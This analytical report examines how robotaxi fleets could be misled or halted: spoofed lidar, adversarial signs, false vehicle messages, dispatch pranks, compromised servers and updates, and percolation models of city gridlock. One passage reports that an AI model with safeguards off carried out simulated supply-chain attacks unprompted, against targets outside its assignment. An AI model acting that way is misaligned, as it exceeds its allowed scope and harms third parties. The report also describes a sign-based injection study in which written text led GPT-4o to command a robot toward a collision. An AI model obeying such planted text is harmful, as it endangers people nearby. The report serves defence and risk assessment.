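False laser returns can also disturb a car's estimate of its position. In experiments on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, for three common lidar positioning methods. Lidar matching normally exposes a false satellite position, so a car that relies heavily on it could lose its best check against one. The tests covered lidar-based methods, and other sensors in a complete robotaxi might have limited the error.

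Another weakness of this research is that many experiments use fixed recordings, in which the car's reaction doesn't change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car that swerves gets its next picture from its new position, where it may recover or get into worse trouble. *AD²* (2026) describes closed-loop testing as "still rarely adopted" in research on attacks against automated driving. In its own closed-loop simulations, interfering with only some of the camera's frames made driving significantly worse.

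### Software without separate checks

Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end driving software, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into a planned path. Such a model may learn to compare readings from different sensors and track objects over time, but it has no separate stages where engineers can see whether it rejected a false object.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tests printed patterns against planners of this kind, using recorded drives rather than a moving car. For one planner, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In a closer look at a single drive, the patterns raised collision rates but never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane.

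Some experimental driving software uses vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. Engineers hope that a model with broad general knowledge will cope better with scenes missing from its driving data. But these models also read text in the scene, which can override what the rest of the picture shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading words reduced the accuracy of 99 such models by an average of 26%.

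In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that instruct a car to do something unsafe. They tested the signs on DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about a scene before it chooses an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, DriveLM chose the attacker's intended action in about 82% of pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the signs raised that rate from 33% to 51%.

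They then tested printed signs using a small laboratory robot with another robot blocking its path. The correct command from GPT-4o was to stop. Its command was to go ahead in 88% of cases with a sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with a sign beside the route, and 4% without a sign. One of its written answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as evidence that it was safe.

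These percentages don't carry over to robotaxis, which combine purpose-built software with several kinds of sensor. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model might be better at rejecting strange signs. But Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading ability, so general improvements in models may not solve the problem by themselves.

An altered stop sign exploits a difference between what people and software see. With a home-made sign that says to drive into something, a person would read the same words as the software but ignore them because the sign has no authority. People do make a similar mistake when they obey a stranger in a high-visibility jacket who waves them on, as most drivers will.

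### What human drivers make of altered signs

Human drivers are more vulnerable to missing signs than to subtle stickers. In February 1996, three teenagers died in Florida when a lorry hit their car at a junction where the stop sign was missing. A jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter for removing it, but an appeal court later overturned the convictions. A robotaxi might have stopped, because its stored map would normally include the stop, and so might a driver who knew the junction.

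Few people would mistake the adversarial pictures designed by Ma and colleagues for real traffic signs. The researchers showed still images to 121 participants and asked whether each contained a real sign. About 21% said yes for the adversarial pictures, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the adversarial pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find one strange enough to report. None of the participants was driving, and people who only glance at the pictures while driving at speed could respond differently.

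Different human drivers, like vehicles running the same software, can make the same error at the same place. A false detour arrow, for example, could send many drivers who don't know the area down the wrong road. There seem to be no good figures for how many drivers follow a sign that someone has moved. Some would notice that it conflicts with their memory of the route or their phone's directions, and others would follow the car in front.

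### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's cars have made the same mistakes as one another without anyone trying to deceive them. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a motorway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into motorway lanes where roadwork was under way.

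*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, gives two reasons why a Waymo car could enter a closed lane. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave higher priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. In the second case, a car could enter the lane even if it had recognised the construction zone, because the planning software ranked the dangers wrongly. The filing mentions no collision.

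The recall covered 3,871 cars, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It was the company's second recall in just over a month, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The filing gives dates for 13 incidents, a small number for a fleet of that size, but 12 of them happened on just two days. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and a badly marked closure could mislead several in one day, but the Waymo cars also shared a defect. The recall is more useful evidence of correlated failure than a laboratory test because complete cars made the mistake on public roads.

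The case also shows how long a correction can take. After the April incidents, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff responded to closures. These measures did not prevent the Bay Area mistakes a month later. On 19 May, the day after those mistakes, the company's safety committee imposed new restrictions. Waymo began updating the cars' software on 16 June, resumed motorway trips from 25 June, and had updated every car by 29 June.

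A restriction can therefore take effect within about a day, but finding, testing and installing a repair took almost six weeks. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other motorway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also let remote assistance do more for a car that enters a zone. This should help a single car, but it adds work for the same staff whom the December blackout overwhelmed.

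### Cones on bonnets

People can stop a robotaxi without giving it false information. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars to protest against the companies' expansion. The cars' sensors detected a real object where there should not have been one, and stopping was a reasonable response. But the cars then stood still until someone took the cones off, whereas a human driver would have got out and removed the cone.

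The same method works on every car, but each car needs its own cone and a person to place it. Someone also has to remove the cone, which is easy if a passenger or passer-by helps and slow if a recovery crew has to cross the city. A large, organised group could probably block a district for an evening, but it would be in view of the cars' cameras and could not reach cars that the company had kept away.

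Vandalism can affect more than the damaged vehicles if the operator suspends service in response. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, arson destroyed several Waymo cars, and Waymo suspended its service throughout the city centre.

### The reach of an altered sign

An altered sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, and lidar spoofing usually affects even fewer. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) note that an attacker can typically target only one vehicle at a time. In their simulations, the targeted car's software compares its scan with those of nearby cars and finds objects that only one car has detected. This method would suit a fleet well, provided the cars can trust one another's radio messages.

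The number of robotaxis misled by an altered sign depends on how quickly the company operating them reacts. Suppose ten robotaxis pass the sign every hour and all misread it. About five are affected if the company diverts its cars after half an hour, and 240 if it takes a day. Human drivers would keep passing the sign until someone reported it and a road crew replaced it, but fewer of them would be fooled.

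The company first has to notice the error. A robotaxi that brakes for a false stop sign on an open road will probably annoy someone or send a request for help. If one drives through a junction because it missed a hidden stop sign, the error may go unnoticed if nothing was coming. Comparing each detection with the map could reveal both kinds of error, but not when they involve temporary signs, which matter most at roadworks.

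An operator can quickly close one junction to its fleet, but an attacker could then put up another false sign elsewhere. Waymo's cars similarly entered construction zones in the Bay Area after the company had responded to such incidents in Phoenix. If new signs kept appearing, an operator might have to withdraw its cars from a whole city or type of road while engineers worked on a repair. Waymo restricted motorway driving for more than five weeks after about 13 mistakes at roadworks. An attacker might therefore disrupt far more cars by causing the operator to withdraw them than by misleading them with signs.

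## When messages, fleet services or software updates are compromised

If ten robotaxis passed an altered sign every hour, a fleet of 4,000 would take more than two weeks to pass it, even if no car came twice. A message from the company's server can reach all 4,000 within seconds because every car stays connected to the server. The company also needs that connection to call the cars back when something goes wrong, so it can't simply remove it.

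The table lists the routes by how far a false input can travel, starting with the shortest reach.

| Route | What the vehicle trusts | What a false input changes | What should reject it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside controllers and radio messages | The traffic light, or messages about signals and nearby vehicles | Waiting times, or sudden braking | Hardware limits in the controller, road detectors, the car's own sensors | Usually one junction, or a city if someone enters the control centre |
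| Traffic and map data | Reported speeds, closures and lane layouts | The route, or where the car expects a lane | Speeds measured by the fleet's own cars, live sensor data | Cars with trips through the area |
| Dispatch | Trip requests from customers | Where empty cars go | A limit on the number of cars sent to one street | Free cars within range |
| Company servers | Commands and advice from the company | Whether and where a car drives or stops | Strict control of who can send commands, and the car's refusal of unsafe advice | Every connected car |
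| Over-the-air updates | Software with the company's signature | Anything the software controls, including the other checks | Tests before release and on a few cars first | Every car that installs the update |

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a number that a sender computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a toy example, the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The sender condenses the message into a number, say 4, raises it to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The receiver raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the number condensed from the message. Real keys are so large that it is impractical to work out the secret key from the public one. Vehicle messages use a different kind of arithmetic, but their signatures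 serve the same purpose.

A matching signature shows that the message came from someone with the secret key and that nobody changed it on the way. The check doesn't test whether the message is true, so a car travelling at 50 km/h can send a validly signed report that it is standing still.

In the American system for vehicle messages, each enrolled vehicle receives certificates that authenticate its keys. According to Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, these certificates keep out senders that aren't enrolled, and time stamps help expose old messages that someone has recorded and resent. But a compromised vehicle with valid certificates can keep sending false but plausible messages.

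A car needs a second source to check the content of a message. Medam proposes a design that compares each reported vehicle with what the receiving car's lidar, radar and cameras detect, but gives no test results. Radio messages are most useful for things the car's sensors can't detect, such as a vehicle braking hard beyond a bend, so software that ignores every warning the sensors can't confirm will also ignore some real emergencies. Vehicles typically send these messages ten times a second, so there is no time to ask a person.

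*A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) cites research in which sensor fusion made vehicles more robust against false messages, but warns that an attacker might blind the sensors while sending them.

Certificates are another shared dependency. Comert and colleagues point out that wrongly revoking an emergency vehicle's certificate could endanger lives, because other equipment would reject its genuine messages.

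### One false car at a junction

People have deliberately attacked traffic signals, including at least one attack by insiders. In August 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles traffic engineers illegally accessed the city's signal control system and disconnected the lights at four busy junctions. The city needed days to restore full control. No crashes were reported, and all the vehicles caught in the resulting jams had human drivers.

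Signal controllers in the United States normally have a separate hardware unit that prevents green lights for conflicting directions. If the controller tries to show them anyway, the unit switches the lights to flashing red. An intruder can therefore delay traffic much more easily than cause collisions. But flashing red means an all-way stop, and a robotaxi that is cautious at dark signals may be just as hesitant there.

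Some newer controllers also use messages from passing vehicles, so an attacker with an enrolled vehicle doesn't have to break into the controller. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG sets the length and order of green lights from the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. It had reduced total delay by 26.6% in road tests in Arizona and California. The researchers assumed that one vehicle near the junction was sending false positions and speeds with valid signatures.

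One false report could make I-SIG keep everyone else waiting, although it should have little effect on software that seeks the signal plan with the lowest total delay for all vehicles, typically more than 100. Roadside computers were slow, and the developers had limited the software to planning two stages ahead, so each direction got only one green light in the plan. If a false report showed a car arriving very late, the software held the green light for it.

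In 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, the most harmful false message raised the estimated total delay by an average of 68.1%. I-SIG had reduced delay to 73.4% of its original level, so a 68.1% increase brings it to 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234 times that level, or 23.4% higher than without I-SIG.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a real junction for an hour at a time, using traffic they had filmed and counted there. They also tested a version that planned five stages ahead.

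| Share of cars that send messages | Added delay, two stages planned | Added delay, five stages planned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Planning further ahead nearly removed the problem when every car sent messages, because the software could serve the late car in a later green light. It made the problem much worse when only some cars sent messages. The software then had to estimate where the other cars were, and a single false report of a stopped car could make it infer a whole queue in front of that car. With five stages to plan, it could also repeatedly postpone real drivers while it served cars that didn't exist. Queues in the left-turn lanes eventually spilled over and blocked the adjacent lanes. In one such jam, 22% of drivers needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

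The mixed case is the realistic one, since the US government expected it to take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have the equipment. But the delays were simulated, and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the junction and its software. One vehicle could affect only one junction. Comert and colleagues estimated that attacks on connected signals would cause much smaller delays, of at most 17%. Delays were probably larger in the 2018 study partly because its attacker tried out several false messages before each signal change and sent the most harmful one.

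The obvious defence is to check the messages against a sensor that the sender doesn't control. Chen and colleagues suggest adding cameras or using the detectors many cities have already buried at stop lines, which a car that exists only in radio messages would not trigger.

Roadside units also set their clocks using satellite signals. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes field tests in which false satellite signals degraded the units' service and eventually stopped it, and the system did not detect the manipulation. Vehicles would lose the affected unit's messages, which matters little as long as they can drive without them.

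The I-SIG study didn't include an automated fleet. A robotaxi that reads traffic lights with its cameras, as Waymo's do, would wait in the same queue as the human drivers around it. The attack would become a problem for the fleet if many robotaxis needed remote help in the resulting jam.

### False messages between vehicles

A false message can also affect cars that never received it. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 sent false messages and another 150 could react to the messages they received. In one recorded sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, and that broadcast influenced another vehicle. The second message would pass any check of its signature or content because it was true.

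The simulation is better evidence of how an effect spreads than of how often that would happen. A fifth of all vehicles were attackers, and the researchers turned off message security. They also turned off the simulator's usual safe-distance rule for the reacting vehicles while a message was controlling their speed. A robotaxi with working lidar would still measure the gap ahead itself.

Whether false data causes a crash depends heavily on what the data changes. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, modelled ten cars on a 300-metre circular road. Some had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and the rest had simulated human drivers. None was a robotaxi. Each attack lasted up to 30 seconds and affected one to three cars.

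| What the attack did to a car | Collisions in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Made it ignore the cars directly ahead and follow one farther away | In every arrangement, even with one attacked car |
| Gave it out-of-date information about the car ahead | Only when two attacked cars were neighbours |
| Fixed the speed used by its cruise control | Only when two attacked cars were neighbours |
| Gave it information meant for another car | None |
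| Slightly falsified its own speed | None |
| Combined out-of-date information with information meant for another car | None |

The combined attack did less harm than out-of-date information alone, so adding one attack to another doesn't always increase the harm. Falsifying speed did no harm, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are harmless because the researchers chose a very small error. They also modelled cars travelling at almost steady speeds in a single lane, with no driver taking over when cruise control fails.

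The result for neighbouring cars is probably the most relevant to fleets. When a car has bad information, the one behind it can often still react normally. If one car in a hundred has a fault, the car behind a faulty one will almost always be sound. But if the fault is in a company's shared software, any two of its cars driving one behind the other will both have it. Robotaxis queueing outside a depot or a stadium are likely to be in that position, though at low speed.

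### Phantom traffic jams

Navigation services estimate traffic from the movement of phones and cars, and people can fake that movement. In 2020, the German artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin, while Google Maps showed a jam on a nearly empty street. In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel used simulated users to create a false jam in the navigation app Waze.

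Some people have sent false reports to navigation services for their own convenience. In Takoma Park, Maryland, a resident reported fake accidents on Waze to keep its users off his street. He misled drivers, all of them human, only for a while, because data from the phones of other people driving past showed that his reports were false.

A robotaxi with false traffic data takes a worse route but still detects the lane and the car ahead. Many robotaxis with the same data may take the same worse route, as human drivers did when Google Maps led about a hundred of them into the mud near Denver. A robotaxi company has an advantage here because it can compare the reported speeds with those of its own cars. *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* (2025) mentions earlier research that looks for inconsistencies of this kind in traffic data from vehicles.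 However, the check works badly for a false closure, because if every car avoids the street, none will find it open.

False map data is more serious than false traffic data if it changes lanes, stop lines or speed limits. A car should rely on its sensors when they contradict the map, but it must then also handle the many places where the map is right and the sensors are wrong. A company can reduce the risk by accepting a map change only after several cars have confirmed it, but this delays the update when the change is real, such as when a street has just flooded, until several cars have reached the water.

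### Fifty cars to one dead end

In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, gathered 50 people at dusk on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. When the cars arrived, nobody got in, and Waymo charged each person $5, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Pranksters DDOS Attack* (2025). The charges would have totaled about $250.

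Waymo responded by shutting down its service in the immediate area, as Bedigan (2025) reported in The Independent. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, adds that rides remained unavailable until the next morning. Most of what is known comes from Walz, who made the prank public only in October, and Waymo didn't answer Fortune's request for comment. It seems well established that the cars came, but it is unclear how long they blocked the street.

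Walz called it a DDoS (distributed denial of service), an attack in which many computers flood a service with requests until it can't cope. The comparison is fair, although nobody broke into anything. The orders came through Waymo's own app, and each one looked like an ordinary trip. No signature or password would have stopped them, because the orders were genuine except that the customers didn't intend to travel.

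The same attack can work on human drivers. In September 2022, attackers sent false orders to Yandex Taxi in Moscow, drawing dozens of human-driven taxis to one district and causing a jam that lasted roughly 40 minutes. The drivers had followed an app much as a robotaxi does. But a driver who sees a row of colleagues waiting at the same address can cancel, leave and tell the others why.

Dispatch software could apply a similar rule by limiting how many empty cars it sends to one street at once. The limit can be low for a dead end, but it is harder to set outside a concert hall, where 50 people may really need cars at the same time. Only one such prank has been publicly reported, and a company that sets the limit too low to prevent another would lose business every weekend.

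### Through the company's servers

A dispatch request can send a car somewhere inconvenient, but someone with access to the company's systems may be able to do more. The nearest real precedent happened in Austin, Texas, in 2010. A car dealer had fitted its customers' cars with devices that could sound the horn or prevent the engine from starting if a customer missed a payment. A former employee used a colleague's account to send these commands to more than 100 cars, which then failed to start or sounded their horns continuously. These cars had human drivers, and the devices could not stop a running engine.

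Flaws discovered later had a much wider potential reach. In 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues found a flaw in Kia's web systems that let them unlock, start and locate most Kias built since 2013, using only the number plate. Curry and Shubham Shah then found a flaw in a website for Subaru's employees that gave similar access to cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Both companies fixed the flaws before the researchers published them, and there is no evidence that criminals had used them before then. All these cars had human drivers, and neither flaw gave access to steering or brakes.

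Attackers can gain remote access to driving functions. In 2015, two researchers used a Jeep's mobile connection to cut its power on a motorway. The journalist driving it knew that something would happen. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The flaw was in the vehicle and its network connection, not in a company server.

None of this shows that a robotaxi company's servers have similar flaws. But robotaxis have a greater need to follow server instructions automatically, because no driver is there to carry them out. An EU risk assessment cited in *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* classifies communication systems as critical because they connect to both vehicle control and the companies' back-end systems.

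Waymo's robotaxis can reject remote advice that doesn't fit what their sensors detect, which should keep them from obeying an intruder's order to drive into a wall. An order to stop is much harder for a car to reject. Companies have good reasons to keep such an order available, and most safety checks treat stopping as the cautious choice. A false order to stop can therefore pass a check that would block a false order to go, and it works on every car at once.

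An intruder could also turn the servers off, which would affect the cars in the same way as the accidental server failures at Cruise. The defence against both is a car that can get off the road without help. A false order to stop immediately would prevent the car from doing so, so the company has to control who can issue such an order and for how many cars.

No such intrusion at a robotaxi company is publicly known. A company might keep a small one quiet, but one that stopped a hundred cars in traffic would be hard to hide.

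### When the update is the fault

An over-the-air update can change everything a car's other checks depend on. If new software makes the car rely on its map over its cameras, the cameras no longer protect it from errors in the map. The car normally checks for the company's digital signature before installing an update. This blocks software from outsiders but not mistakes by the company's own engineers, because their updates carry a genuine signature.

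In the best-known example, which involved Windows computers rather than cars, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its customers on 19 July 2024. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed or were about to. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights. Customers could not delay this type of file, even if they were careful with other updates. CrowdStrike soon had a correction, but many computers could not start up to download it, so technicians spent several days repairing them by hand.

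The CrowdStrike crashes were an accident, but a deliberate attack could hardly have been more effective, because the file came from a trusted sender and ran in a part of the system where an error stops the whole machine. Less than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but they included check-in desks and hospital systems that many other people depended on.

Attackers have also used a company's genuine signature. In an attack discovered in December 2020, intruders at the American software company SolarWinds inserted their own code into a program before the company signed it. As many as 18,000 customers installed the compromised program. The intruders were spying rather than stopping machines, and again the attack did not involve cars.

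In October 2025, a faulty over-the-air update left some Jeep Wrangler hybrids without drive power, in some cases while they were moving. Their human drivers could at least try to steer to the side as the cars slowed.

How well the CrowdStrike comparison fits a robotaxi fleet depends on how fast the company sends out updates. In June 2026, Waymo's fix for construction zones took 13 days to reach all 3,871 recalled cars. At that average pace, a faulty update would have reached about 16 cars in 78 minutes. Companies can also deliberately update in stages, so that a fault shows up in the first few cars. A small configuration change is more worrying because a company may have good reason to send it to every car at once, for example to mark a blackout.

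When the fault appears also matters. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers almost immediately. If robotaxis install updates at the depot, a fault like that leaves them parked there, which is expensive but blocks no roads. A fault that appears only in heavy rain or on a certain date could pass the tests, reach the whole fleet and then stop the cars in traffic. An accidental fault might be delayed this way by chance, but intruders who alter an update can choose the delay.

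The repair may be easier for robotaxis than it was for CrowdStrike's customers, because a company owns or manages its cars and can keep the previous software version on board for them to restart with. But if the new software breaks a car's connection or its ability to restart, somebody has to go to the car, and the recovery crews in San Francisco struggled with 62 cars in one evening.

### How much skill would an attacker need?

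Causing harm through servers and updates has so far required expertise, which limits how many people could do it. AI systems that find and exploit software flaws may reduce the expertise needed. Louay Abdelkader, a product director at QNX, told Hong that AI lets attackers find flaws and develop attacks far faster than before. He has an interest in saying this because QNX sells software to carmakers.

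More independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which reported in September 2026 on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Such attacks reach victims through software or services they already trust, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

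If a model can complete such an attack unprompted, a person who directs one may no longer need every skill involved. This is an inference, because the tests did not measure how much the model helped an unskilled person. The public version of Astra also refuses advanced cyber requests. The tests were run entirely in simulation and involved no vehicles, so they don't show whether a model could get into a robotaxi company's servers, obtain its signing keys or write an altered update that still drives a car well enough to pass the company's tests. Companies can use the same models to look for flaws in their own systems before someone else does.

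Skill was never the obstacle for the simplest disruptions. Walz needed 50 people with the Waymo app, and Weckert needed a handcart.

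## How stopped vehicles turn into city-wide gridlock

Fifty robotaxis stopped in a dead end disrupt one street. Stopped cars bring a whole city to a halt only when they block enough lanes, on busy enough roads, for long enough that the queues behind them join up.

### What one stopped car does to a lane

A stopped car reduces a road's capacity by more than the lane it blocks, because drivers behind it have to slow down and merge, and drivers in the next lane have to let them in. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes estimates of this effect on motorways from the 2010 Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference. The last column shows the capacity that would remain if the road lost only the blocked lane's share.

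| Lanes in one direction | Capacity left, car on the shoulder | Capacity left, car in a lane | Share of lanes still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 67% |
| 4 | 99% | 58% | 75% |

*Incident Capacity Reduction on Four-lane Freeways Using Real World Data* (2015) found that four-lane freeways kept 70% of their capacity with one lane blocked, so the manual may be too pessimistic for that case. The paper attributes part of the loss to distracted drivers, who use the open lanes less efficiently.

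On a city street, where a car stops matters more. A car stopped at the stop line keeps those behind it from using the green light, while one stopped halfway along the block leaves other drivers room to merge.

### How the queue reaches the previous junction

Suppose 1,200 cars an hour use a street with two lanes in one direction, and a stopped robotaxi near its far end lets only 600 an hour get past. The queue grows by ten cars a minute. If the street is 200 metres long and each car takes up 8 metres, the two lanes hold 50 cars, so the queue reaches the previous junction after five minutes. Traffic engineers call this spillback.

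If the robotaxi moves after two minutes, about 20 cars will have queued. The street can normally carry 1,500 cars an hour, which is five more a minute than are arriving, so the queue takes another four minutes to clear. A 40-minute stop would fill this street and several behind it. At three in the morning, when 300 cars an hour arrive, no lasting queue would form.

Once the queue fills the street, drivers who enter the junction behind it may get stuck there and block the cross street too. FHWA cites a definition of saturated traffic that has three grades. In local congestion, some cars don't get through on their green light, but the queue causes no other problems. In extended congestion, queues run back through earlier junctions and reduce the traffic those junctions can carry. Regional congestion begins when queues from different junctions join. In the worst case, they form a loop around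 a block in which every driver is waiting for the one in front to move.

### Robotaxis that wait for one another

Automated vehicles can also block one another in a loop without a traffic jam. If four cars arrive at a junction together and each gives way to the car on its right, none of them moves. Human drivers usually break the tie by waving or edging forward. *STCLocker* (2025) presents a tool that searches simulated traffic for such deadlocks among several automated vehicles. The tool was effective at finding them, which shows that software that drives well alone may cooperate badly. Because the simulations were designed to find deadlocks, the results don't measure how often they occur on real roads.

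In April 2024, TechCrunch reported that six Waymo robotaxis had blocked a motorway on-ramp in San Francisco. Cars from one fleet are likely to get stuck together like this because they react similarly to the same obstacle. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), which lists incidents involving stopped automated vehicles, recommends that cars pausing for bad weather choose places that don't block lanes or ramps. Otherwise, a company can cause a jam by suspending its service.

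The jam then delays the crews sent to clear it, as happened in San Francisco both during the December blackout and on 4 July. If the first cars to stop are at the front of the queue, a recovery crew may have to clear a path through dozens of occupied cars to reach them.

### Percolation and the half-closed grid

A few streets full of stopped vehicles are a local problem as long as drivers can go round them. Researchers can use percolation theory to estimate what share of streets must close before a road network breaks into disconnected parts and detours between them are no longer possible. The statistician Simon Broadbent and the mathematician John Hammersley introduced the theory in 1957 to study how fluids pass through porous materials.

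As streets close at random, the road network breaks up suddenly. Most junctions stay connected for a long time because there is nearly always another route. Near a critical share of closed streets, the last connecting routes disappear and the network splits into disconnected parts. Theodore Harris and Harry Kesten proved that this share is exactly half for an infinite square grid, and *A short proof of the Harris-Kesten Theorem* gives a simpler argument.

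The symmetry of the grid suggests why the threshold is half. Traffic can cross a square city from west to east unless an unbroken barrier of closed streets runs from north to south. The barrier passes from block to block across the closed streets, and the blocks also form a square grid. When half the streets are closed, an open route and a barrier are therefore equally likely.

Streets with several lanes are harder to close. If each lane is blocked independently with probability q, all k lanes of a street are blocked with probability qᵏ. Half the streets are closed when qᵏ = 0.5, so the critical value of q rises with the number of lanes. The table also gives the average number of stopped cars per street at that critical value, assuming cars stop at random and one is enough to block a lane.

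| Lanes per street | Critical value of q | Average stopped cars per street |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.7 |

It therefore takes nearly seven times as many stopped cars to gridlock a city of three-lane streets as a city of single-lane streets. The actual difference may be larger, because the calculation treats a street as closed even if the stopped cars are far enough apart for others to weave between them.

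### Real streets and clustered stops

Real street networks break apart more easily than an ideal grid. In *Robustness and Resilience of cities around the world*, Abbar, Zanouda and Borge-Holthoefer (2016) removed street segments at random from maps of 54 cities until the largest connected part was no bigger than the second largest. This took the removal of between 17% and 35% of the segments, depending on the city. The average number of streets meeting at a junction was between 2.3 and 2.9 in these cities, compared with four in an ideal grid. Real networks have many three-way junctions and dead ends, which leave fewer ways around a closure.

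If closing a quarter of the streets is enough to disconnect a city's street network, the critical value of q drops from 0.71 to 0.50 for two-lane streets and from 0.79 to 0.63 for three-lane streets.

When Abbar and colleagues instead removed the road segments that lay on the largest number of shortest routes, every city's network broke up before 10% of segments were gone. Cities that coped well with random closures often did badly under these targeted ones. In *Resilient by Design*, Boeing and Ha (2024) simulated more than 2.4 billion trips in over 8,000 urban areas and likewise found that closing the most central junctions did severe damage. Robotaxi breakdowns aren't targeted, but the cars spend much of their time on busy streets, where the passengers are, so an accidental fleet stoppage probably falls between the random and targeted cases.

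The lane calculation also assumes that stops in neighbouring lanes are independent, which is doubtful for cars with the same software. Suppose each lane has a 20% chance of being blocked. If the lanes are independent, a three-lane street closes completely 0.8% of the time. If a shared fault always blocks all three lanes together, the street closes 20% of the time, or 25 times as often.

Clustering can also limit the damage. Ten robotaxis stopped in a line block one lane, just as one would. If a fleet stops mostly around a stadium, that district may gridlock while traffic keeps moving in the rest of the city.

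### The Manhattan simulation

The best-known application of percolation to disabled cars is *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), by the physicists Skanda Vivek, David Yanni, Jesse Silverberg and Peter Yunker. They asked what would happen if someone disabled many internet-connected cars at once, wherever each happened to be. The cars could have human drivers, so the study is not specific to robotaxis.

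The physicists first simulated individual cars on multi-lane roads to see when disabled cars blocked the rest. From this they derived a formula for the chance that a road is impassable at a given density of disabled cars. They then applied the formula to Manhattan's street map and checked which parts remained connected.

The road network broke into disconnected parts at about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane. That is about 10% of the cars that would fit on the road bumper to bumper, and about 30% of those present in moderate traffic. Parts of Manhattan lost access to hospitals and fire stations. Fewer than roughly 2,500 disabled cars had little effect on the borough as a whole. Even that number is far above normal, since Manhattan has at most about 30 simultaneous accidents on an ordinary day.

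Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), the university's announcement of the published version, instead puts the threshold at 20% of cars stopped at rush hour. With that many stopped, someone might still "inch around a few blocks" but could not cross town. The two percentages probably describe the same threshold, because a smaller share of cars has to stop when the streets are fuller. Thirteen stopped cars per kilometre of lane make up 30% of traffic at 43 cars per kilometre and 20% at 65.

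Emergency vehicles would be slowed well before the road network split into disconnected parts. According to Georgia Tech, disabling 10% of cars at rush hour, or 20% in moderate daytime traffic, would keep them from getting through the city quickly.

The physicists consider these thresholds conservative, so a real attack might need fewer cars. Their model treats each road as either open or blocked, places the disabled cars at random, and leaves out spillback, panic and people walking in the road. Yunker expects cities without Manhattan's regular grid to be more fragile, which fits the results from the 54 street maps.

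Other simplifications instead overstate the gridlock. In the model, nobody pushes a car to the kerb, drives over a pavement or turns back, and every disabled car stops where it is. The results therefore describe the first minutes after a sudden mass failure better than the hours that follow. The physicists also make no claim about how likely such an attack is.

### How fast the jam spreads

Vivek (2021), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, added the missing spillback. He simulated a grid of 80 single-lane roads, each 200 metres long with room for 25 cars, and blocked some of them. The average trip used five roads, so blocking one road affected about 6% of trips. Blocking 40 affected about 90% of trips at once.

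The drivers on those trips then joined the queue, and every 25 stopped cars filled another road. If h roads are blocked at first and S cars are stopped, the share of trips that run into the jam is

1 − (1 − 5/80)^(h + S/25)

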